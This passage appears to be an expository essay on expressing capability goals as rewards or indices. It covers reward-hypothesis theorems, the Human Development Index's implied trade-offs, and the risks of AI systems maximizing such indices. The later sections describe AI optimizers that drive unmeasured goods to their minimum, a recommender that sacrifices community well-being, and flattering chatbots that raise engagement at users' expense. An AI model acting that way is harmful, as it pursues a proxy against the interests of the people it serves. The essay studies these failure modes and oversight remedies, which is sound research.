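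Bowling, Martin and colleagues worked out the exact conditions in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022). Completeness and transitivity must now hold for gambles as well as for certain outcomes. Continuity here requires that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y. Strict priority violates this version of continuity, as it did the earlier one. These three conditions and a fourth, independence, are the standard axioms of expected utility, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s. Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition, about time.

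Independence requires that mixing the same third option into both sides of a comparison doesn't change the result. A minimum requirement for one good can violate it. Suppose the town wants the best health available, provided that the expected score for political voice is at least 40. It prefers A to B because B leaves voice at 20. Now suppose the town will toss a coin, adopting D on heads and either A or B on tails. With A on tails, expected health is 60 and expected voice is 52.5. With B on tails, expected health is 72.5 and expected voice is exactly 40, so this option meets the minimum and wins on health. Adding the same half chance of D to both sides has reversed the ranking. No system that maximizes the expected value of one score can rank the options this way.

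This reversal isn't necessarily a problem for someone who shares Nussbaum's view of thresholds, because it comes from applying the minimum to an average. The town could instead score each outcome 1 if it meets every minimum and 0 if it doesn't, then maximize the expected score. A scores 1 and B scores 0. The toss between A and D scores 1, and the toss between B and D scores 0.5, so the order stays the same. This rule also fits the purpose of a threshold better, because residents who end up with a voice score of 20 gain nothing from the 60 they would have had if the coin had landed the other way.

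Newer work has narrowed the objection in a similar way. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that having many drives does not by itself refute the reward hypothesis, because a fixed formula can combine them. If the weights change with circumstances, those circumstances can be included in the system's description of its situation. The paper argues that the hypothesis does fail for goals with minimum criteria that apply to expected values, as in the coin-toss example. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes more broadly that a reward can encode only goals without incomparability or incommensurability. The claim about incomparability follows directly from completeness. The claim about incommensurability holds if the word means that one good trumps all others, since continuity excludes such a good. It does not hold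 if the word means that goods such as health and political voice lack a natural common unit, because the conditions do not require one.

### What a sum of rewards can rank

Under Bowling and colleagues' fifth condition, an event that comes before two possible futures can shrink the difference between them by a fixed discount but can't otherwise change how they compare. Goals that involve balance often violate this condition.

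A nurse serves two villages, north and south, on Monday and Tuesday. Her schedule is acceptable if she visits each village once, in either order, and unacceptable if she visits the same village twice. Suppose each day's reward depends only on the day and the village, and a schedule's score is the sum of its daily rewards. North then south must score higher than north then north, so visiting the south on Tuesday must earn more than visiting the north. But south then north must also score higher than south then south, which requires the reverse, so no such reward can score both acceptable schedules above both unacceptable ones.

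A reward that depends only on the present situation and action is called a Markov reward. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) showed that some tasks have no such reward, and gave efficient algorithms that decide whether a given task has one and construct it if so. The nurse's problem is easy to fix by counting Monday's visit as part of Tuesday's situation. The fix gets harder as more of the past matters. A system that looks after people's schooling and health over decades might have to keep a long record of what each person has already received.

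Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, proved a result that bears directly on goals with several parts. They start from several separate rewards and a rule for ranking strategies by their expected totals on each. (A strategy fixes what the system does in every situation. Researchers call it a policy.) A single Markov reward in the same environment can reproduce the ranking only if some weighted sum of the separate rewards does. Four natural rules fail except in trivial cases:

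- strict priority among the rewards;
- making the lowest total as high as possible;
- meeting as many thresholds as possible;
- maximizing one total once another has reached its threshold.

The weighted sum 101 × voice + health represents strict priority for voice when scores are whole numbers. But a strategy can include chance, so its expected voice can be 20.5 or 20.0001, and no multiplier is large enough to preserve strict priority in every such case.

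The proof depends on a strict requirement that the reward rank every strategy correctly. If the reward only has to rank one chosen strategy first, Skalse and Abate show that a suitable reward always exists, provided that the strategy does the same thing whenever it is in the same situation. A defender of the reward hypothesis could say that this is enough, since the designer only wants the best strategy. Skalse and Abate reply that training in a complex environment seldom finds the best strategy, so the order of the others matters too. In the table of weights, for example, a weight of 0.48 on political voice puts A first, with B only 0.3 points behind. A system that falls slightly short of the best option could easily settle on B, which leaves voice at 20.

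Skalse and Abate also consider goals that depend on what is possible. An instruction such as "you should always be able to return to the start" does not require the system ever to go back. Capabilities have the same form, since a person can have the ability to vote without voting. If the designer fully understands a particular environment, an ordinary reward can express such a goal, for instance by listing every situation from which return is possible. But except in trivial cases, no single reward expresses it across all environments. A list of the places where a resident can vote would be wrong as soon as a polling station closed or a bus route changed. The designer would then need a system that uses its knowledge of the town to work out what people can still do, and Skalse and Abate only sketch how one might train it.

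These results concern what a reward can express, and they don't tell the designer which preferences to choose. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare rewards to a notation whose meaning lies in preferences between ways of behaving. A reward of 7 means nothing alone, and two sets of numbers that look different can stand for the same preferences. On this view, a town can't discover how much political voice is worth by inspecting the reward. It has to settle its preferences first and then find out whether rewards can express them.

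### Keeping the numbers apart

A designer who wants strict priority can use a list of numbers instead of a single one. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, build on a theorem that Melvin Hausner proved in 1954. If a ranking of gambles meets all the usual conditions except continuity, lists of numbers can represent it, and the first number on which two lists differ determines which gamble ranks higher. They show that two numbers are enough when one outcome is so bad that any chance of it makes a gamble worse than every safe one. The first is the probability of avoiding that outcome, and the second is the expected value of what happens if it is avoided.

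In their illustration, a system can go left or right, and the high reward is on the right. The system goes left if going right is more dangerous, and right if the danger is the same either way. If the designer instead subtracted a penalty for danger from the reward, the system might accept some danger for a large enough reward. Like ordinary systems, their two-number systems have one fixed strategy, without any randomness, that is best from every starting point. Systems that maximize one total subject to a limit on another can lack such a strategy.

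Shakerinava and colleagues say that the approach suits only objectives that cannot be traded off, which may be uncommon in practice, and that optimizing this way remains difficult. Another problem arises if the bad outcome is, say, a resident losing the vote. Nearly every real policy carries some risk of that, and the risks will rarely be exactly equal, so almost every choice would depend on that risk alone. A policy that lowered the risk by one in a million would be chosen over one that doubled life expectancy.

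Some language models are now trained with a milder priority for one aim over another. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) concerns search agents, which are language models that look things up before answering. Their reward is a score for the answer, from 0 to 1, plus 0.25 times a score for progress in finding the right material, also from 0 to 1. A fully correct answer therefore earns more than a completely wrong one, however good the searching was, just as an extra point of voice outweighed any amount of health under the 101 formula. But when the scores of two answers differ by less than 0.25, better searching can outweigh the better answer. An answer worth 0.6 with perfect searching earns 0.85, more than an answer worth 0.8 with no progress in searching.

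The researchers added the two scores because the answer score can't distinguish between an agent's attempts at a question when all of them are equally good or bad, while the search score still can. Before settling on a weight of 0.25, they tested several weights on thousands of saved attempts to see how often the search bonus would reverse the order of two attempts whose answers differed in quality. A town could check its own weights the same way, by counting how often they rank a policy that fails a minimum above one that meets them all. But good searching is mainly a means to a good answer, which gave the researchers a natural standard for judging when the bonus was too large. Health and political voice are both valuable in themselves, so neither provides a standard for setting the weight of the other.

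## What trade-offs do the weights in a human development index imply?

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has ranked countries since 1990 by the Human Development Index (HDI), which Sen helped to design. The index combines three dimensions into a single number: a long and healthy life, access to knowledge and a decent standard of living. Governments compare themselves by it every year. The index records achievements, so strictly it measures functionings, but UNDP treats each dimension as a proxy for capabilities.

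UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) set out the calculation. Each indicator has a minimum and a maximum, which UNDP calls goalposts.

| Indicator | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth (years) | 20 | 85 |
| Schooling a child starting now can expect (years) | 0 | 18 |
| Schooling adults have had, on average (years) | 0 | 15 |
| National income per head (2021 dollars, adjusted for local prices) | 100 | 75,000 |

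An indicator's score is the distance from its minimum to the actual value, divided by the distance from minimum to maximum. UNDP takes logarithms of income first, on the ground that each extra dollar does less to expand what people can do. It then averages the two schooling scores. That leaves three numbers between 0 and 1: *I*<sub>L</sub> for life expectancy, *I*<sub>E</sub> for education and *I*<sub>Y</sub> for income. Until 2010 the index was their arithmetic mean:

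HDI = (*I*<sub>L</sub> + *I*<sub>E</sub> + *I*<sub>Y</sub>) / 3

Since then it has been their geometric mean, the cube root of their product:

HDI = (*I*<sub>L</sub> × *I*<sub>E</sub> × *I*<sub>Y</sub>)<sup>1/3</sup>

UNDP's worked example is Benin in 2023. Life expectancy of 60.8 years gives an index of 0.628, schooling gives 0.396, and income of 3,806 dollars gives 0.550. The geometric mean of the three indices is 0.515, which puts Benin in the low human development category. Their arithmetic mean is 0.525.

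UNDP justifies the goalposts in very different ways. It sets the minimum life expectancy at 20 years because no country in the twentieth century had a lower one. It sets the minimum income at 100 dollars to allow for farming and household work that official statistics miss. The maximum for schooling is 18 years, roughly the time needed for a master's degree. None of these reasons concerns how much a year of life should count against a year of school or a dollar, although the goalposts help to determine this.

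### The price of a year of life

We can use the geometric formula to calculate how much a country's income would have to rise to keep its HDI unchanged if life expectancy fell by one year. The calculation has four steps, where *L* is life expectancy and *Y* is income per head.

1. Education is the same before and after, so it drops out. The maximums are constants, so they drop out too. The score stays the same if (*L* − 20) × ln(*Y*/100) stays the same.
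2. Losing one year removes a share 1/(*L* − 20) of the first factor.
3. The second factor must therefore grow by about the same share, which is an increase of ln(*Y*/100)/(*L* − 20).
4. One more dollar raises the logarithm by 1/*Y*. So the number of dollars needed is

*Y* × ln(*Y*/100) / (*L* − 20)

Under the arithmetic formula, losing a year of life expectancy always lowers the health score by 1/65 of a point, and the income score must rise by the same amount to offset it. This requires an income gain of *Y* × ln(750)/65, or about 10.2% of income in every country. Both results are exact for small changes and close for a whole year.

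The table applies the two formulas to two invented countries, one poor and one rich, and to four real ones. The figures for Costa Rica and Kuwait come from UNDP's *HDR25 Statistical Annex HDI Table* (2025), and those for India come from *India enters high human development category*, an EdexLive news report on the 2026 edition of the index.

| Country | Income per head | Life expectancy | Dollars for one year, geometric | Dollars for one year, arithmetic |
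|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, poor | 1,000 | 55 | 66 | 102 |
| Benin | 3,806 | 60.8 | 339 | 388 |
| India | 10,332 | 72.5 | 913 | 1,052 |
| Costa Rica | 23,417 | 80.8 | 2,101 | 2,385 |
| Kuwait | 56,612 | 80.4 | 5,941 | 5,766 |
| Invented, rich | 60,000 | 82 | 6,190 | 6,110 |

These amounts are per person per year, so the price one person pays for an extra year of life is their total over all the years she pays. Someone in the invented poor country who gave up 66 dollars a year for 55 years would pay about 3,600 dollars, or 3.6 times her annual income. In the rich country, the same calculation gives about 508,000 dollars, or 8.5 times annual income.

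Costa Rica and Kuwait have nearly the same life expectancy, but in the index an extra year of it is worth almost three times as many dollars of income per person in Kuwait as in Costa Rica. That ratio follows from the logarithm of income, the geometric mean, and the minimum values for income and life expectancy; no one at UNDP chose it.

Under the geometric mean, the trade-off rates don't depend on the maximums. If UNDP raised the top of the life expectancy scale from 85 to 105 years, every country's HDI would fall, but the ranking of countries and the trade-off rates would not change. Under the arithmetic mean, the same change would lower the value of a year of life expectancy at an income of 1,000 dollars from 102 dollars to 78, because each year would be a smaller share of the wider scale. With an arithmetic mean, choosing the ends of a scale therefore also sets weights, even if each dimension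 has a stated weight of one third.

The index counts income only up to 75,000 dollars, a level that nine countries exceeded in 2023. One was Brunei, with 75,827 dollars. If Brunei lost a year of life expectancy, no rise in income could make up for it in the index.

India's HDI reached 0.700 in 2025, the lowest score in the high category. With the 2025 goalposts, one year less of life expectancy would have left it at about 0.695, in the medium category, and about 970 dollars more income per head would then have returned it to the high category. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026) gives the rise in the global HDI in 2025 as only 0.001. For a country with India's figures, a rise of that size could come from twelve more weeks of life expectancy or 200 dollars more income per head, and the total alone doesn't show which.

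### Zimbabwe and the 154 years

Martin Ravallion, who directed development research at the World Bank, was the first prominent critic of the new formula's trade-offs. In *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2012), he argues that most users won't realize how far the change reduced the weight on longevity in poor countries relative to rich ones. The first and last rows of the table also show this effect. Switching from the arithmetic to the geometric mean lowers the implied value of an extra year of life by about a third in the poor country and barely changes it in the rich one.

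Ravallion's most striking case is Zimbabwe, which had the lowest HDI in 2010, at 0.14. The next lowest was the Democratic Republic of Congo, at 0.24. He calculated that Zimbabwe would need a life expectancy of 154 years to catch up if its income and schooling stayed the same. Much of this is due to the cube root in the index. To raise the index by a factor of 1.7 through one dimension alone, that dimension's score has to rise by a factor of 1.7 cubed, or about five.

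Zimbabwe's low income was also part of the problem. The minimum for income was then 163 dollars, and Zimbabwe's recorded income was 176, so its income score was almost zero. Ravallion's answer implies a life expectancy of about 47 at the time. At that level, a year of life counted for as much in the index as about 50 cents of annual income. If life expectancy had dropped by five years, to 42, income growth of about three dollars per head would have left the index unchanged.

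With today's minimum income of 100 dollars and nothing else changed, the implied value of an extra year of life in Zimbabwe would have been about 3.70 dollars instead of 50 cents. That is still very little, but changing the minimum, a decision about how to count unrecorded farm work, would have raised it about sevenfold.

Ravallion objects to the weight on schooling for the opposite reason, calculating that the new index values extra schooling at many times its economic return. Under the 2025 formula, one more year of schooling for the average adult in Benin is worth about $1,170 per head, or 31% of national income. Under the arithmetic mean, it would be worth 22%. Economists commonly estimate that a year of school adds about 10% to a worker's earnings.

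Whether that is a defect depends on what school is for. A defender of the capability approach will say that reading also lets people follow politics, deal with officials and enjoy novels, so earnings are the wrong measure. Francisco Rodríguez, who worked on the 2010 report, went further. According to Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, he held that the money values implied by the index are irrelevant to it and that it is "incorrect" even to calculate them. Ravallion found this puzzling, because Rodríguez also criticized the old index for assuming constant trade-offs. The objection is fair, since anyone who prefers one set of trade-offs to another has accepted that an index has them and that some are better than others. Rodríguez could still reject dollars as the unit, but the problem with Zimbabwe is just as visible in index points.

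### Should a year of life count the same everywhere?

In *Recasting Human Development Measures* (2018), the economist Sudhir Anand, who has written on the index with Sen, asks how much one more year of life expectancy adds to a country's HDI. Under the old formula, it added the same amount everywhere, about 0.005 with the current goalposts. Under the new formula, it adds more where income and schooling are higher. He thinks this violates an ethic he calls the "universality of life claims", and that a measure of human development should never value a year of life less because the people who live it are poor.

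Anand also rejects UNDP's 2010 argument that the geometric mean stops changes in any dimension from going unnoticed. He gives the example of a country that scores 0.5 on health, 0.4 on schooling and 0 on income. If health rises to 0.8, the arithmetic mean rises from 0.3 to 0.4, but the geometric mean stays at 0. He recommends going back to the old index, partly because it was a sum, so analysts could say what percentage of a country's score came from each dimension.

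How much Anand's objection matters depends on how close a country is to a minimum. Under the new formula, one more year of life expectancy adds HDI/(3 × (*L* − 20)), which is about 0.0042 for Benin and 0.0046 for Costa Rica, but was only about 0.0017 for Zimbabwe in 2010. Benin and Costa Rica are close because Benin's lower income reduces the value of a year while its lower life expectancy raises it. The arithmetic mean also meets Anand's objection only in index points. In dollars, it values a year at 102 where income is 1,000 and at 6,110 where income is 60,000, because a dollar moves the logarithm sixty times as much at the lower income.

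*On Human Development Indicators* (Fleurbaey, 2018) defends giving an extra year of life a higher value in richer countries. Fleurbaey imagines a person who could live an extra year with the income and education of either Italy or Zimbabwe. She would choose Italy, so the extra year is worth more to her there. He argues that an index of how well a life goes should reflect this difference, because equal values would ignore the quality of life in each year.

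Fleurbaey separates how good a situation is for those who live in it from how much priority they have when we judge the world as a whole. He reads each country's HDI as a measure of the first only, so the HDI doesn't imply that the world should save Italians first. A second formula, which gives more weight to those who are worse off, should then combine the countries. Suppose that formula counted equal percentage gains in HDI as equally important. An extra year in Benin would raise its HDI by 0.82%, and an extra year in Costa Rica would raise Costa Rica's by 0.55%. The year in Benin would then have about one and a half times the priority, although it adds fewer HDI points.

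This is a good answer to Anand on what the index means, but Fleurbaey concedes that UNDP doesn't publish the second formula. He thinks readers may mistake the list of countries for a judgement about the world, which he urges UNDP to add. Until it does, an official who directs aid to wherever it adds most to the total of all countries' HDIs is using a rule that both Fleurbaey and Anand reject, and an AI system given the same instruction would apply that rule more thoroughly.

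Fleurbaey's defence of the minimums is less convincing. He accepts that a country's score falls to zero when one dimension reaches its minimum, but replies that this is right if the minimum marks a catastrophe that makes everything else irrelevant. By that test, UNDP chose its minimums for the wrong reasons. It set the minimum for schooling at zero years because societies can subsist without formal education, which suggests that having none is not catastrophic. Fleurbaey himself says that an illiterate person can have a rather rich life, and he suggests setting the minimum at a negative number of school years to allow for what families teach.

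UNDP's Inequality-adjusted HDI uses a geometric mean across people as well as across dimensions, so a country scores lower if its schooling or income goes to a few people. One person without schooling would reduce that mean to zero, so UNDP adds a year to everyone's schooling before it measures the inequality. Adjusting for inequality lowered India's score for 2025 from 0.700 to 0.490. The index can't show whether the people with the least schooling also have the shortest lives, because the data for the dimensions come from different sources.

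### Better trade-offs, worse rankings

The two means are members of one family. Fleurbaey writes it with a number *σ*, the elasticity of substitution, which sets how easily a high score in one dimension makes up for a low score in another:

HDI<sub>σ</sub> = [ (*I*<sub>L</sub><sup>*r*</sup> + *I*<sub>E</sub><sup>*r*</sup> + *I*<sub>Y</sub><sup>*r*</sup>) / 3 ]<sup>1/*r*</sup>, where *r* = 1 − 1/*σ*

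As *σ* grows without limit, the formula becomes the arithmetic mean. As *σ* approaches 1, it becomes the geometric mean, and as it approaches 0, only the lowest dimension counts. The formula can also score the four policies for the invented town. The last column shows how many health points one point of political voice is worth under policy B, where health is 95 and voice is 20.

| *σ* | A | B | C | D | Winner | Health points for one of voice, at B |
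|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (arithmetic mean) | 58.3 | 65.0 | 53.0 | 53.3 | B | 1 |
| 2 | 57.9 | 59.6 | 52.8 | 53.2 | B | 2.2 |
| 1 (geometric mean) | 57.4 | 53.4 | 52.6 | 53.1 | A | 4.75 |
| 0.5 | 56.4 | 41.1 | 52.1 | 52.9 | A | 22.6 |
| Close to 0 (lowest column) | 45 | 20 | 44 | 50 | D | No limit |

All five rows weight the three columns equally, and three different policies win or come close. The geometric mean moves A ahead of B without any change in the weights, as its supporters want. But it still ranks B second, above C and D, although B fails the minimum for political voice. If B scored 25 for voice instead of 20, it would beat A as well. A geometric mean penalizes a shortfall heavily, but a high enough score elsewhere can still make up for it.

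Fleurbaey values the geometric mean because it rewards balanced development and penalizes countries that have a high income from natural resources but neglect schools and clinics. The penalty is mild for countries far from the minimums. Adults in Kuwait average 7.6 years of schooling, against 12.7 in Georgia, where income is little more than a third of Kuwait's. Kuwait's index would be 0.016 higher than Georgia's with the arithmetic mean, and it is 0.008 higher with the geometric mean.

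Ravallion preferred an index devised by the economist Satya Chakravarty, which averages a power of each score, such as its square root. With square roots, it ranks options in the same order as the formula does at *σ* = 2. An extra year of life then adds the same amount to the index whatever a country's income, which answers Anand's complaint, although it adds less as life expectancy rises. In the invented poor country, the price of a year would be 82 dollars, compared with 66 under the geometric mean and 102 under the arithmetic mean.

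Defenders of the HDI pointed to its results, which *What the new HDI tells us about Africa* called odd for an index that critics accused of a built-in bias against Africa. In *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution*, Zambrano (2017) found that Chakravarty's indices clearly have more sensible trade-offs than the HDI, but that the HDI ranks countries more sensibly. He traced each fault to particular assumptions behind the two formulas and showed how to build an index without them.

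The town's table has a similar pattern. A resident may think 2.2 points of health for a point of political voice is a more reasonable rate than 4.75, yet the index that uses the 2.2 rate ranks B first. So a designer who checks only the trade-off rates, or only the ranking, can approve an index that fails the other check.

### Where weights could come from

All these formulas give each dimension a weight of one third. The trade-off rate depends on the weights, the scales and *σ*, so changing the weights is only one way to change it. It is the most visible way, though, and there are many proposals for setting the weights. In a survey of these methods, the economists Koen Decancq and María Ana Lugo divide them into those based on data, those based on value judgements and those that combine the two.

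Equal weights are the usual choice when nobody has a reason to favour one dimension, but they still assume that moving across the full scale of one dimension matters as much as moving across the full scale of another. In the HDI, raising life expectancy from 20 to 85 years counts as much as raising income per person from $100 to $75,000. The number of dimensions also affects how much each one counts. If the town split health into physical and mental health and kept equal weights, health's share of the total would rise from a third to a half.

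Statistical methods take the weights from patterns in the data. One common technique, principal component analysis, chooses the weights that make the total score vary most across the options. In the town, health and schooling rise and fall together across the four policies while political voice moves the other way, so the technique would give voice a weight with the opposite sign, and more voice would lower the score. Four policies are far too few for real use, but adding more would not remove the difficulty, because overlap between two measures doesn't show that either of them matters. Another method gives more weight to whatever most people already have, on the theory that going without something common is worse. It assumes that a hardship counts for less when many people share it.

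Experts can set the weights instead, often by dividing 100 points among the dimensions. The town would first have to decide who counts as an expert, and a panel of doctors might not agree with a panel of teachers. An expert who gives health 50 points is saying that health is important, but the effect of those points depends on where the health scale begins and ends, which she may not have seen. It would be better to ask her how many points on the health scale she would give up for one point on the voice scale, starting from a particular policy.

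The town can also put this question to the public by showing residents pairs of policies, asking them to choose, and working out the rates that best fit their answers. That gives the weights a democratic basis, but an average rate may not match anyone's view. For example, if half the residents would give up one point of health for a point of voice and the other half would give up four, the average is 2.5. People also answer from their own circumstances, and residents who have never had any say in politics may not ask for much.

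Economists often prefer to infer people's preferences from what they do or how they feel. Market prices work for things that people buy, but they reflect what people can afford, and some things, such as the right to vote, have no market price. Surveys of life satisfaction can provide weights without prices. If satisfaction rises by 0.02 with each extra point of health and by 0.01 with each extra point of voice, health gets twice the weight. This assumes that things matter to the extent that they make people satisfied, which Sen disputed with his example of the contented slave. A variant scores each person's life using her own trade-off rates. This respects disagreement, but two people with identical health, schooling and voice can then receive different scores, and an official still has to decide how to compare them.

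The last method gives each country the weights most favourable to it. The reasoning is that a country that does well on health has probably made health a priority, and that nobody can then blame a poor result on unfair weights. For the town, an analyst would find, for each policy, the weights that bring its score closest to the best score any policy gets with those weights. A, B and D would all reach 100%, and C, which A dominates, would reach 93%. The method therefore shows that C is a bad choice but leaves the other three tied. B reaches 100% because its most favourable weights can ignore political voice. Analysts usually limit the weights to prevent this, but someone then has to choose the limits. In the town they would have to be strict, because B would still tie with A for first place if voice had to carry half of the total weight.

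## What goes wrong when a system maximizes an accurate capability index?

Suppose the town has settled on its weights and records every figure correctly. An official who uses the index to compare four finished policies can at worst pick the wrong one of the four. An AI system that can move money between programs has many more options. It will look for the allocation with the highest score, which may be one that nobody on the council would have proposed.

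Suppose a new district starts at zero on both health and political voice and has a budget of 100. A point of health costs 1 and a point of voice costs 1.25. If the index is a simple average of the two, each unit of money adds 0.5 to the score when spent on health and 0.4 when spent on voice. These rates stay the same however much the system spends, so it spends the whole budget on health. The district ends up with 100 for health, 0 for voice and a score of 50. The designers weighted the two equally, presumably because they thought them equally important, yet the residents have no say in politics because health was 20% cheaper.

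Small changes in cost can shift the whole budget from one capability to another. If a point of voice costs 1.01 and a point of health costs 1, everything goes to health. If the cost of health then rises to 1.02, everything goes to voice. Overestimating the cost of health by 2% would have the same effect, even if the scores for people's capabilities were accurate.

A defender of simple averages can reply that real costs aren't constant. The first vaccinations and polling stations do a lot of good for little money, and later gains cost more. Suppose a health score of *h* costs *h*²/100 and a voice score of *v* costs 1.25 × *v*²/100. A system maximizing the same average then buys about 75 points of health and 60 of voice. This is a good reply wherever costs rise, but a designer who relies on it has to know that they rise for every good the system can buy.

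The geometric mean, which UNDP now uses for the HDI, avoids the extreme even at constant costs, because 100 for health and 0 for voice gives a score of 0. With the original costs, the system spends half the budget on each good and buys 50 points of health and 40 of voice. But it still trades one for the other. Suppose a point of voice now costs 1.40. The system again spends half the budget on voice, which drops to about 36, below the town's minimum of 40. The district could have afforded 44 points of health and 40 of voice, which meets both minimums, but the system rejects that option because its geometric mean is 42.0, compared with 42.3 for 50 and 36.

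### A planner that maximizes the HDI

Some governments announce their HDI rank and their hopes of improving it. *The human development index as a criterion for optimal planning* (Engineer, King and Roy, 2005) works out what a government would do if it pursued the highest possible score on the older, arithmetic version of the index. In the paper's model, a planner divides the economy's output among education, health care and consumption, which covers everything else people use. Education and longer lives make the economy more productive. Above a certain minimum, extra consumption doesn't help people live longer or learn more.

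The planner with the highest HDI holds consumption at that minimum. The index includes income, but income measures what the economy produces, regardless of who uses it. A dollar moved from households to clinics still counts as income, and it also raises life expectancy. Giving income a larger weight wouldn't raise consumption either, and would at most change how the planner splits the money between education and health.

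Engineer and colleagues see it as an advantage that the plan is egalitarian even though the index has no term for inequality. If the minimum is the same for everyone, everyone consumes the same amount. But that amount is only the least that keeps people healthy and in school. UNDP put income in the index to represent a decent standard of living, and Engineer, King and Roy (2008), in the published version of the paper, conclude that including it doesn't secure one. They would drop income from the index or count only what remains after spending on health and education.

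The model covers a single period and leaves out investment and incentives. If a real government took nearly everything people earned, they would probably work less, and the fall in output would lower the government's score. That would limit the cuts to consumption. Switching to the geometric mean would not limit them, because the argument requires only that the score rises with schooling and life expectancy.

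### Goods that the index leaves out

Consumption suffers in this model because it uses up resources and adds nothing to the score. In the town, play and affiliation are in the same position. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study the general case, with a "human" who stands for any designer and a "robot" that stands for any AI system. They make four main assumptions:

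1. The human cares about several attributes of the world, and more of any of them is better for her.
2. The attributes compete. A constraint, such as limited money or time, rules out some combinations, and raising any attribute uses up some of what the constraint allows. Each attribute also has a lowest possible value.
3. The robot's objective covers only some of the attributes, and it rises whenever one of those rises.
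4. The robot keeps improving the world by its objective until it can get no further.

Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value. Suppose the town's system had settled with some play left. It could still raise its score by removing a little play and using the freed money or time for a little more health, so the state wasn't final. This proof doesn't depend on how much the human values anything, so a reader who shares Nussbaum's view that capabilities have no common scale can accept it.

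The second theorem concerns how bad the result is for the human, and it does need a single utility for her. For any level of utility, however low, and whichever attributes the objective covers, the robot will eventually push her to that level or below, as long as some omitted attribute can fall far enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this holds exactly when the feasible states above any given level of utility form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, a large enough change to the world in any direction must be either impossible or bad for her. This is usually so if each attribute matters less, or takes more resources to raise further, as it increases.

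Their example is a system that recommends posts to users. The designer's utility is the sum of advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Users' attention is limited, so the squares of these four numbers can add up to at most 100. The system's objective includes only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 2 each and the other two at about 6.8 each, for a total utility of 17.6. As the system shifts attention towards revenue and engagement, utility rises until it peaks at 20, when all four are at 5. The system keeps going until revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 each and the other two are at 0, which leaves a utility of 14.1, less than at the start.

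The designer would have been better off if the system had stopped optimizing early, so *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) groups the result with works that aim to reduce such risks by limiting how hard a system optimizes.

The second assumption requires capabilities to compete, and whether they do is an empirical question. Some support each other, as in the case of Vasanti's loan. If friendships keep people healthy, a system that maximizes health will protect friendships, but only up to the point where they stop improving health. The Global Flourishing Study, a survey of more than 200,000 people in 22 countries and one territory, offers evidence on both sides. According to Harvard Gazette's *The things that money can't buy* (2026), richer countries tend to score higher on financial security but lower than middle-income countries on relationships and meaning in life. Within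 countries, however, more financially secure people tend to find more meaning. These are correlations, so they don't show that economic growth caused anyone to lose friendships.

Chatbots provide a more direct case. *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) describes an experiment in which Ibrahim and colleagues assigned people to more or less flattering chatbots for three weeks. People with the more flattering chatbots were more likely to come back for more conversations, so a company that maximized return visits would count those chatbots as a success, even though their users reported less satisfaction with their in-person social contacts.

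Nobody has a complete list of what matters to people, so this problem can't be solved by putting everything that matters into the index. *ImpactBench*, a project to measure how AI affects people, is based on the premise that no definitive list of human outcomes is attainable, and *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) allows experts to add and revise its categories.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two other remedies. One is to require the robot to leave every omitted attribute unchanged. Gains on the objective are then real gains, provided the objective values the included attributes as the human does. They admit it is hard to make a system avoid affecting a large and unknown set of things.

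The other remedy is to let the human change the objective at regular intervals or switch the robot off. This guarantees nothing if the robot may wreck an omitted attribute for a tiny gain elsewhere, so the result assumes that the robot wastes nothing. The human should then include the attributes that currently add the most utility for the resources they use. In the example, those are revenue and engagement until all four attributes reach 5. If she updates the objective often enough, each step is an improvement. Combining both remedies, and trading only the most valuable attribute against the least valuable at each step, leads to the best possible state.

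For the town, this would mean a council that reviews the index regularly and can replace it. The council needs to notice that playgrounds are closing and judge how much that matters, which it can do without a score for play. It also has to act before the system goes much further, so a yearly review may be too slow for a system that can reallocate the budget every day.

### One person's loss in a rising average

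Even a complete index has to combine scores across people as well as across goods. Nussbaum holds that each person is an end, so gains for others don't settle what a society owes to someone who has lost out. An average, however, lets some people's gains offset others' losses. The table shows the political voice of five residents under two invented plans.

| | Residents 1 to 4 | Resident 5 | Mean | Geometric mean |
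|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Plan 1 | 65 | 10 | 54 | 44.7 |
| Plan 2 | 75 | 10 | 62 | 50.1 |

A system that maximizes the mean would choose either plan over the present situation. The geometric mean across people, which UNDP uses in its inequality-adjusted HDI, correctly ranks plan 1 below the present situation. But it ranks plan 2 above it, even though plan 2 leaves resident 5 no better off.

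The protection also weakens as the population grows. Suppose everyone in a town of 10,000 people starts at 50, and one resident's political voice falls to 10. The arithmetic mean stays the same if each of the others gains 0.004 points. The geometric mean stays the same if they each gain 0.008, which is twice as much but still less than a hundredth of a point. The index also doesn't change if a resident at 60 and another at 30 swap places, although the first has lost half of what she had.

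Ruan and colleagues want flourishing to become a governing objective for AI systems, and they recognize this problem. They ask for measures that account for how benefits are distributed, and for protection against unacceptable losses in any one dimension or group. They also say their framework isn't ready to serve as a reward function, because nobody has calibrated its weights or tested it in a field trial.

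### A planner rewarded for equality times productivity

The best-known experiment with an AI system that sets policy for a whole population is a simulation, *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022). In it, four or ten AI agents gather resources, trade and build houses. The agents differ in skill, and each learns to balance its after-tax income against the effort of working. Another AI system, the planner, sets the tax rate for each income bracket, and the revenue goes back to the agents in equal shares. Each run lasts ten tax years of 100 days.

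In one version, the planner's reward was the increase in the product of equality and productivity. This product ranks outcomes as their geometric mean would, so a 1% fall in productivity is worth accepting for a little over 1% more equality. The agents and the planner learned at the same time, which made training unstable because each change in tax rates altered what was best for the agents. Zheng and colleagues therefore started without taxes and introduced them gradually.

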